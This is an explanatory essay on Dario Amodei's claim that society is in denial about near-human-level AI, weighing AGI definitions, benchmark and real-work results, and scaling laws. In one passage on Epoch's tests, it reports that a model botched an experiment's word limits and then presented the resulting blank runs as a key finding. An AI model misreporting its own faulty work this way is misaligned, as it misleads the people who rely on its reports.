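# Dario Amodei's claim that society is in denial about human-level AI

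## What Amodei said, and the argument it contains

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that AI models were close to the level of human intelligence and that society had largely failed to recognise it. He compared the situation to a tsunami that people can see on the horizon but explain away as a trick of the light. American and Indian news outlets repeated the comparison, and at least one reporter turned it into a claim that people are "in denial". The comparison depends on separate claims about what AI can do, how fast it is improving, what most people expect and what governments have done, and some of these could be true while others are false.

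Amodei came to AI from biophysics. In the interview transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he recalls despairing that proteins were too complicated for people to understand, and thinking that early neural networks might help. He worked at Baidu, Google and then OpenAI, where he says he led research for several years. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela led a group of former OpenAI researchers in founding Anthropic, with a focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). He told Kamath that he and his co-founders were convinced that models improve enormously with more data and computation, and that models able to match the human brain would have huge economic, geopolitical and safety implications, so "we better get this right". Amodei therefore expected human-level AI before Anthropic existed, and he built the company on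 that expectation. Its stock market listing in late 2026 implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

Kamath co-founded the Indian stockbroker Zerodha and hosts *People by WTF*, a podcast aimed at young Indians who want to start companies. He recorded the conversation in Bangalore, according to his description of the episode. The video came out on 24 February 2026 and runs for a little over 68 minutes, according to Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a summary page with the same title as the video. Eight days earlier, on 16 February, Anthropic had opened its first Indian office, also in Bangalore, and the India AI Impact Summit had begun in New Delhi, as The National reported in *AI firm Anthropic opens its first office in India to expand operations* (2026). Kamath and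 Amodei spent much of the hour on careers, start-ups and India's software industry, and Kamath pressed Amodei more than once on his motives.

### The tsunami passage

The passage is from Amodei's answer to a question about his outlook. Kamath had read two of his essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes what AI could do for the world, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which describes its dangers. He took them as a turn from optimism to skepticism. Amodei disagreed, saying that he had had both the benefits and the dangers in mind all along and that each essay had taken him about a year to write. Kamath asked again, "But have you had a change of perspective?"

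Amodei replied that overall he had not, because the good news and the bad news roughly cancelled out. The good news was that researchers had learned more than he expected about what happens inside AI models (a field called interpretability), and that work on making models behave as their developers intend (alignment) was going well. The bad news was that he saw no "wider recognition in society of what's about to happen", which surprised him because he believed we were "so close to these models reaching the level of human intelligence". He compared the situation to a tsunami "so close we can see it on the horizon", which people dismiss with explanations such as "Oh, it's not actually a tsunami. That's just a trick of the light."

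He then turned to risk, saying that the public had not become aware of the dangers and "therefore governments haven't acted to address them". Some people, he added, even held an ideology of accelerating as fast as possible. He ended his answer by saying that the technical work had gone "maybe a little better than I expected" and societal awareness "maybe a little worse", which left him about where he had been a few years before. In context, the tsunami remark is part of a fairly balanced assessment and a milder complaint than the headlines suggest.

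The answer also combines the complaint that people do not see how capable AI is about to become with the complaint that they do not see how dangerous it might be. These are separate issues, since an enthusiast for acceleration may fully expect human-level AI within a few years and think the dangers are small. When Amodei explains why governments have done nothing, he cites a lack of awareness of the risks, not of the capabilities.

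### Whether he said "denial"

The word "denial" does not appear in the transcript. It appears in Telecomlive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning*, an account of the episode's trailer, where the reporter paraphrases Amodei as warning that too many people are in denial about the coming disruption. Landymore, in *Anthropic CEO Warns of "Tsunami" on Horizon*, took Amodei to be suggesting that if you disbelieve him, you are "simply lying to yourself". The Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026) describes people convincing themselves that the wave is not real, and Kamath's own description says society is "actively ignoring" it. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, writes that many people merely "remain ignorant", and NDTV's *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One's Ready'* says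 society underestimates how close the models are.

Ignorance, underestimation and denial are different accusations. Someone can be ignorant of the wave, or can see it and misjudge its size. Denial, in the sense that matters here, means turning away from a conclusion that one's own evidence supports. It is the most serious of the charges because it faults the person and not just what the person knows. Amodei's image fits denial, since the people on the beach can see the water and invent reasons not to believe their eyes. But in the sentence just before the image, he complains only that recognition is missing, which would be equally true of people who had never heard of the matter. "Denial" therefore describes the metaphor fairly but overstates the plain claim that introduces it.

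His other statements of the complaint do not make clear which he means. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his worry that government, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him on 13 February, according to SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"*. In Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he first asked Amodei what had changed most in three years. Amodei answered that the technology had gone roughly as he expected, and that the biggest surprise was "the lack of public recognition" that AI was nearing what he called "the end of the exponential". SmarterX explains the phrase as the last stretch, in which AI systems reach the top of every test pegged to human ability. Amodei did not mean that progress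 was about to stop.

He found it "absolutely wild" that people, including those "within the bubble" (presumably the technology world), were still arguing about the same old political issues. In this account people are paying attention to something else, whereas in the tsunami image they explain away what they see. Amodei gave the two accounts within two weeks of each other.

### How developers train a language model

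Amodei's prediction and his reasons for it depend on how developers make these systems. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's output depends on its weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

In the first stage, pre-training, the program receives a passage from a book or a web page and has to predict the next token. A formula scores the prediction with a number called the loss, which is lower when the prediction is better. The training software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process for trillions of tokens. The model learns rules of grammar and facts about chemistry, to the extent that it learns them, because they help in predicting text,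 and nobody writes them in.

Amodei told Patel about two early OpenAI models that show how much the variety of training text matters. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of fiction, as he remembered it, and getting better at fiction did not make such a model much better at other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the internet, and it began to do things it had not been specifically trained to do. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers. It did this badly, but it had never seen that list before. Amodei's confidence depends heavily on this ability to apply skills to new cases, which is called generalization.

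The second stage is reinforcement learning, or RL, in which the model gets tasks instead of passages to continue. It makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rewards the successful ones, and the training software adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer or run the program, while a novel is much harder to score. Amodei described RL to Kamath as "trial and error in an environment", and said that the data models generate this way were becoming more important than fixed collections of text.

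Both stages use compute, the calculation needed to train or run a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A person doing one operation per second would need about three billion billion years to match that. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls in a regular way as its size, training data and compute grow. These patterns are called scaling laws, and Amodei, speaking to Kamath, compared them to a chemical reaction that produces intelligence.

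### "Predict the future for free"

Kamath's last question was what Amodei knew that he and his listeners did not. Amodei said not very much, since most of his worldview follows from things anyone can see. Over ten years, he had noticed a temptation to dismiss a possibility because it "would be too weird" or because nobody else seemed to expect it. Yet "just extrapolating the simple curve" had repeatedly led to conclusions that almost no one believed. "It's almost like you can predict the future for free," he said, by reasoning about what must follow. But he said the method also needs some empirical knowledge and some intuition, and that he sees people make the mistake of trying to reason from pure logic.

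Amodei's remark at the end of the hour that the evidence is public is important to his argument, because people can only be in denial about evidence they have. If the case for imminent human-level AI rested on secret results inside Anthropic, outsiders could hardly be blamed for not accepting it. Public evidence also means that outsiders can inspect the same curves and disagree about them. The remark is weaker as support for the forecast. Amodei recalled the times when simple extrapolation had beaten common opinion, but he didn't say how often it had failed, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the method is.

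### The seven premises

In the interview, Amodei only once mentions the "country of geniuses in a data center", the phrase most closely tied to his forecasts. It is his name for AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works in millions of fast copies. He brings it up in an answer about robots, saying that machines that also surpassed people in physical work would go beyond that country, because it is "purely virtual". He tells Kamath that AI is close to "the level of human intelligence", a lower and vaguer bar than the one in his essays.

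Pieced together from the tsunami passage, the explanation of scaling and the closing remark, the argument has seven premises.

1. AI models are close to human-level intelligence. Amodei says so outright, with the qualifier "in my view". He does not define the level, and when Kamath asks what intelligence is, he replies with examples: translating, writing code, answering questions about a story.

2. The ability of models has risen predictably with what goes into them, namely data, compute and model size. He dates his own first sight of this to 2019 and GPT-2.

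3. The curve will continue long enough to reach human level soon. He gives Kamath no date, only the words "about to happen".

4. What arrives will transform society. "It's going to transform how the world works," he says of models that match the human brain, while explaining why he left OpenAI.

5. Most people do not expect this.

6. They are explaining it away, as the people on the beach explain away the wave.

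7. Governments have therefore not acted.

The claims about people depend on the claims about technology but do not follow from them. If models do match people across most cognitive work within two years, a researcher who studied the same curves in 2026 and expected them to flatten, for reasons she could state, would have been wrong but not in denial. The "therefore" in the last premise also needs its own evidence, because even if the public is unaware and governments have done little, the cause of the inaction might be lobbying, rivalry with China, or the ordinary slowness of legislatures.

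Amodei has since softened the end of the argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he repeated that a year or two more of scaling would probably produce the country of geniuses, but he was kinder to those who had not believed it. He wrote that AI had seemed a mundane technology, comparable to a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, to people looking only at what it could do at the time, and he granted that its radical effects were not yet visible. That describes an understandable mistake more than a refusal to look. He also wrote that the evidence had become "undeniable" in the preceding months and that many policymakers were now more open to acting on it, though he feared they were at least a year behind.

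## What "human-level intelligence" means and how close models are to it

When Amodei offered translation, coding and answering questions about a story as measures of intelligence, Kamath asked how this differed from what a computer could do five years earlier. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei answered that nobody could then have asked a computer for a one-page essay, or shown it a video of a monkey juggling and asked how many times the ball changed hands. These examples show that models can do more than older software, but not how they compare with people.

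A model could do well on all three measures and still be a poor employee. Translating a page is a short task, and nearly everything the translator needs is on the page. Someone who translates leaflets for a drug company also has to keep the wording consistent with last year's leaflets, notice when the original contains a mistake, find out who can correct it, and remember the answer next time. Programmers do similar work in addition to writing code. "The level of human intelligence" can therefore mean at least four things, and a model may reach one of them years before another.

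1. Conversation: the model can pass for an educated person in an exchange of text.

2. Average performance: the model does as well as an ordinary competent adult on most cognitive tasks, taken one at a time.

3. Expert performance: the model does as well as a specialist on most of those tasks.

4. Whole jobs: the model can take over a job and do all of it, reliably enough that nobody has to check and repair the work.

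Holding a conversation turned out to be far easier for models than doing whole jobs. Three years before their February 2026 interview, Amodei had told Patel to expect systems that would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In the interview, Patel agreed that this had come true but said he still felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a system could automate large parts of office work.

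### Published definitions

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and the higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. These percentiles are among people who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The scale leaves out physical work but requires the ability to learn new skills. Systems are rated on what they can do, even if nobody has deployed them, because laws or customs might keep a capable system out of use.

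In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, with Competent performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. That rating is now out of date, but the scale is still useful because anyone who uses it has to say which people they are comparing models with and how many tasks they mean. Amodei said neither to Kamath. The scale's weak point is the phrase "most cognitive tasks", since researchers have no agreed list of tasks to count.

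*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. The paper scores models on ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of intelligence-test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four points for vision, and none for storing long-term memories. A typical long-term memory task is to recall the main conflict in a film that the user showed the model the previous weekend.

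Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, concludes that the 2025 systems fail this standard whatever their average, because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't settle whether a system that performs only when prompted should count.

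Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, reached the opposite verdict in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, arguing that AGI already exists. According to Johnson's account for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they could point to a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They hold that the best models have met the lower two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on no stronger evidence. They consider it unfair to require a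 machine to know everything or do every cognitive task, since no individual can.

One reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because many people use "AGI" for a system that could do most paid work, as OpenAI's charter does, and neither of the two lower tiers includes a test for that.

Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and Chen is over whether lasting memory is part of intelligence or just something intelligent people normally have. A person with profound amnesia can talk, reason and solve puzzles, and nobody would call them unintelligent, but they could not hold most jobs. Chen and colleagues therefore have a good case that models think at a human level in the moment, though Hendrycks and colleagues have the better one on whether a model could take a person's place.

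When Patel mentioned people who say that "we're basically at AGI" and that only slow adoption hides it, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. This is consistent with his telling Kamath that models were "so close" to human intelligence. But his reason was that the world would look different if AGI had arrived, which suggests that he had in mind a much higher standard than the one Chen and colleagues use.

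### Well-defined problems

Since February, models have surpassed most human specialists on problems with a definite answer. The clearest cases are in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. The proof, which OpenAI released in September, shows that they can. In some of the listed cases, the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the original hypothesis, which dates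 from 1859.

Proofs like these show that a model can do something no person had done. They are weaker evidence about "most tasks", because nobody reports the problems on which the same systems made no progress. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by choosing their problems beforehand. They asked physicists for the hardest unpublished calculations in their fields that had a checkable answer, collected 50 across eleven areas, and kept them whether or not a model could solve them. One problem, about a black hole in four dimensions, required the solver to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and write a program that could solve them despite the points where they become singular. An author of that earlier paper needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before AI agents existed, only a few other experts could have solved it, and that it would have taken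 them several days.

With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without the web both got 46, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. They ran each agent only once, and some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. The exact scores are therefore a little uncertain, but neither issue seems likely to overturn the result.

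Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, though, in which known techniques extend a known result. A physicist normally reaches a calculation like this late in a project, after building a theory, finding a good question about it, and turning that question into something calculable. In the team's experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting, and when asked to suggest new problems, they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they cannot quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. If they are right, Astra is an expert at solving problems that someone else has set, which is the part of a physicist's job that examinations test.

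### Easy questions

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, collected elementary questions that models get wrong, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They included a question only if at least one of five leading models of spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and need no special knowledge, and the failure had to look absurd. Four people then tried each question without tools, and the researchers kept it only if three of them got it right. They wrote three close variants of each remaining question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture, which gave them 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

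They tested 18 models, six times on every question. On a single try, the top five were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter score measures the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose a model gets one question right on five of its six tries and never misses the other three questions. Its ordinary score on the first question is 83%, but four tries picked at random from those six will all be correct only a third of the time, so the whole family scores 33%. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra got 92%, Claude Fable 5.2 got 74%, and the weakest of the 18, a small Google model, got 19%.

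The test shows that models make surprising mistakes, but it doesn't show that they make more mistakes than people do on simple questions. The human volunteers averaged 91% on the original versions of the questions, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that people found hard and kept the ones that models had failed. Nobody asked a person for 16 correct answers in a row, either. Someone who is right 91% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, would manage that about one time in five. The volunteers typically spent about a minute on a question and would surely have done better with more care.

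People and models made mistakes on different kinds of questions. People did worst on the mathematical and rule-following questions and best on the visual ones, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to score lower in the categories that people found easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects.

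Two other tests from November 2026 gave different results on whether models share blind spots. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that all eight models failed all three attempts on 16% of 2,876 visual items, and on 62% of the counting items, although this was before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra. *HumanVQA* (2026) looked at 518 items that at least 85% of its human participants answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of them, and only two were missed by nine or more of the models. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on models, because a second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if the two fail on different items.

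### Why a model can prove theorems and miscount mugs

Part of the explanation is how the tasks are scored. An agent can make a thousand attempts at a proof, and if the checking software accepts one, the theorem is proved. With the mugs, there is no checker and the first answer counts. Success in mathematics therefore measures the best a model can do, while Kelly and colleagues set out to measure something closer to its worst.

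Training also favors mathematics and programming, because a computer can mark the answers and developers can therefore give a model almost unlimited practice. Models also gain a great deal in those subjects from writing out their reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues cut the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did, its strict score fell by 42 points on the mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on the visual ones. This is probably because reasoning in words cannot recover a detail that the model failed to pick up from the image.

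People also have a poor sense of what is easy. Counting mugs seems trivial because people are born with most of what they need to do it, while algebra seems hard because they are born with nothing comparable for it. Amodei made the related point to Patel that evolution gives a brain regions already connected to particular inputs, whereas a language model starts as random numbers. There is no reason to expect the same tasks to be easy or hard for a model.

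Some mistakes look more like bad habits. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had either solved a well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Three of the four human volunteers also accepted a false premise, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that never took place.

Uneven ability alone does not settle whether models have reached human level, since people are uneven too and firms give them work that suits them. The unevenness becomes a problem in jobs that mix tasks a model does brilliantly with tasks it cannot be trusted to do, because someone then has to check all of the model's work.

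### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on eleven tasks its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that it would be fine to hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that every output would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it.

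In one of the failures, Astra was running a small pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful junior researcher would probably have questioned so many blanks. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment.

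Epoch repeated the exercise in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of overall capability. The 65% in October didn't mean that two-thirds of the job was done, because the missing criteria may be the hard ones and a person still has to find the faults. The test is also biased against the models, because tasks can be removed once a model masters them, and the average then covers only the tasks that remain. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

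Scores are lower on other tests of professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) test models in eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be at the very edge of what models can do, so they intended scores to be low. The Remote Labor Index is closer to everyday work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment beneath the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. These results are for models from 2025, so they are a fair guide to what models could do shortly before Amodei spoke to Kamath, but not in December 2026.

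### The video editor who improves over six months

Patel's main objection in February was that models don't learn on the job as people do. He employs video editors, who over many months come to know his taste, his audience and the trade-offs he prefers. He asked Amodei when a model would be able to learn on the job what an editor knows after six months. Patel had tried to build tools for simpler tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, and found that models did "a seven-out-of-ten job". He could explain to a human editor what was wrong and get better results week after week, but he had no way to do this with a model, so he still hired people.

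Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model would have control of a computer screen. It could look up Patel's earlier interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study the history of edits, question Patel and his staff, and use all this to do the job. He thought the main obstacle was reliability in using a computer. He recalled that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of such tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

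To explain how models could learn, Amodei pointed to the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. A model can learn from this text without changing its weights. He said a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human reading, and that learning this way is like learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He gave the example of a new engineer, who may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model simply reads it. Patel answered that programmers are a special case because the code itself serves as a written memory of the job. Amodei took this as support for his view that reading can replace months of experience where the necessary knowledge is available.

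Both of them have a point. An editor learns partly from past edits and viewers' comments, which a model could also read, and partly from Patel's reasons for disliking a cut, which he may have given only in conversation or never put into words. An editor can also take in more than a model's context window holds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through a million words in a little over eight working days and about fifteen million in six months. A window of a million tokens is small beside that, even before any video goes into it. Patel noted that windows had stayed roughly the same size for about two years and that users reported worse results when they filled them. Amodei called this an engineering problem, saying that developers need to train models on longer contexts and find the memory to serve them.

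Hendrycks and colleagues had rejected this reliance on long contexts four months earlier. They call it a "capability contortion", which means using a strength in one area to cover for a serious weakness in another. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They would prefer a separate memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was also working on this kind of continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but he did not think it was essential. He said long contexts and more training "may just be enough", though he was not sure, and guessed that the video editor was one to three years away.

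The evidence since then is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can find its way around unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That is strong evidence that Astra learns quickly within a single session. Computer use has improved too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test Amodei mentioned, taking about 40 minutes a task. But it still failed more than a quarter of the time, which is short of the mastery he said the job would need.

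The closest match to Patel's case is one of Epoch's design tasks. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked for a graphic. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart, while the model made one cluttered with far too much information. The context window contained everything Amodei's argument calls for, but the model still did not learn the taste behind the examples. This was a single task with an older model, so it hardly refutes his argument. A proper test would put a model and a new editor on the same show for six months and then compare them, and no benchmark discussed here lasts nearly that long.

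### Which readings were true in February, and which are true now

Models had reached human level in conversation before Amodei spoke. The GPT-4.5 result was almost a year old by then, so "close" was an understatement if human-level intelligence is defined by conversation.

Calling models "close" to average human performance was defensible in February and is cautious in December. GPT-5's score of 57 points was far from parity, but most of the points it lost were for memory, vision, speed and similar abilities, and models were already strong on ordinary written tasks. By November the best models were outscoring human volunteers on questions chosen because models got them wrong. The leading models now match an ordinary adult on most tasks that come one at a time and fit on a screen. They still fall short of the standard Hendrycks and colleagues set if they cannot retain what they learn from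 one week to the next.

The largest change has been in expert performance. In February, Chen and colleagues were already claiming that models had reached expert level, citing olympiads and PhD-level problems, but many specialists could reasonably have replied that research was different. Since the proofs and the 49 physics problems, they can say that only about work in which somebody has to choose the problem or judge the result. Some people inside and outside the companies now think that models have passed the threshold. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "Greg says AGI is here", presumably meaning Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, was more guarded, calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

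The claim is weakest for whole jobs. Hong and colleagues recall that an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own work "last February", apparently the same month as the interview with Kamath, and that the AI failed every task. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, on a wider set of tasks, the best models met about two-thirds of Epoch's criteria, so the gap appears to be closing. But in November no model yet met the standard for employees. Epoch has so far handed over part of one task, making basic charts, and Patel would still need a human editor.

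## Scaling laws and whether they still hold

Whether models will soon be able to do whole jobs depends on how they improve from here, and Amodei expects them to keep improving because of the scaling laws. He explained these to Kamath by comparing training to a chemical reaction, such as a fire. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said the ingredients are data, compute and model size, the product is intelligence, and "if you don't have enough of one ingredient, the reaction stops". He is right that the ingredients have to go in together, but a model that is short of data keeps improving by smaller and smaller amounts rather than stopping like a fire without oxygen.

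### The two formulas

Amodei is a co-author of the paper that made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. When only one ingredient was in short supply, the loss followed a simple rule:

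- L = (Nc/N)^0.076 when the model was too small,
- L = (Dc/D)^0.095 when there was too little text,
- L = (Cc/C)^0.050 when compute was limited but well spent.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. Nc, Dc and Cc are constants that depend on details such as how the software cuts text into tokens. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. For example, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a fall of about 5%. These relationships, called power laws, held over more than six orders of magnitude. Whether a network was deep or wide hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end, though they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

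Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and built the flattening into the formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these added losses are, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and the amount of text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

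DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. The last term, which comes from the limited text, makes up most of the avoidable loss. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have reached only 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly Gopher's compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, also about 1.94, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

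Chinchilla also showed that Kaplan and colleagues had given developers the wrong advice about how to use more compute. They had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a little over three times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the resulting rule of thumb at 20 tokens per parameter. The older advice came partly from a technical choice that made short training runs look less effective than they could be. Several companies followed that advice and built models too large for their data.

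The episode qualifies Amodei's remark about predicting the future for free. The 2020 paper was right about the general trend, but the instructions drawn from it were wrong, and the error cost a lot of money. The newer constants are also open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling (2024)*, a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

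### What more compute buys

Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the 2020 paper. Increasing compute tenfold then multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11%.

| Compute | Loss, as a share of the starting value |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
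| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Halving the loss takes 2^20, or just over a million, times as much compute. Developers can roughly predict the gain from each step before paying for it, but scaling is very expensive because each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and brings no larger a gain. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), where he describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times as much compute, and that halving it again would take another millionfold increase.

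If the floor is 1.69, as in Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.94, because only the 0.25 above the floor can shrink. With the best split between model size and training text, the formula implies that this part falls by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute and halves with about 90 times the compute. The million-fold figure therefore understates how quickly loss approaches the floor, but it also doesn't show how little loss is left to remove.

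Developers have kept scaling by spending more on compute and using it more efficiently. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about twelve each year, enough to lower the loss by about 12% a year on the 2020 exponent. Fourfold growth for five years would mean about a thousand times the compute. The scaling laws describe how much that would lower the loss, but they cannot show that anyone will be able to supply the compute.

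Ord also explains why companies might reasonably pay the rising costs. A system that could replace more than half of human labor would be worth so much that costs could rise steeply for a long time before the investment stopped making sense. Income from earlier, weaker models may also fund the next training run.

### From loss to useful ability

By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With the 2020 exponent, each step would have lowered the loss by only about 19%, yet users noticed a large difference each time. This is probably partly because loss is averaged over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A small model can already finish a common phrase, so later gains come increasingly from tokens that require knowledge or reasoning, such as the last number in a calculation.

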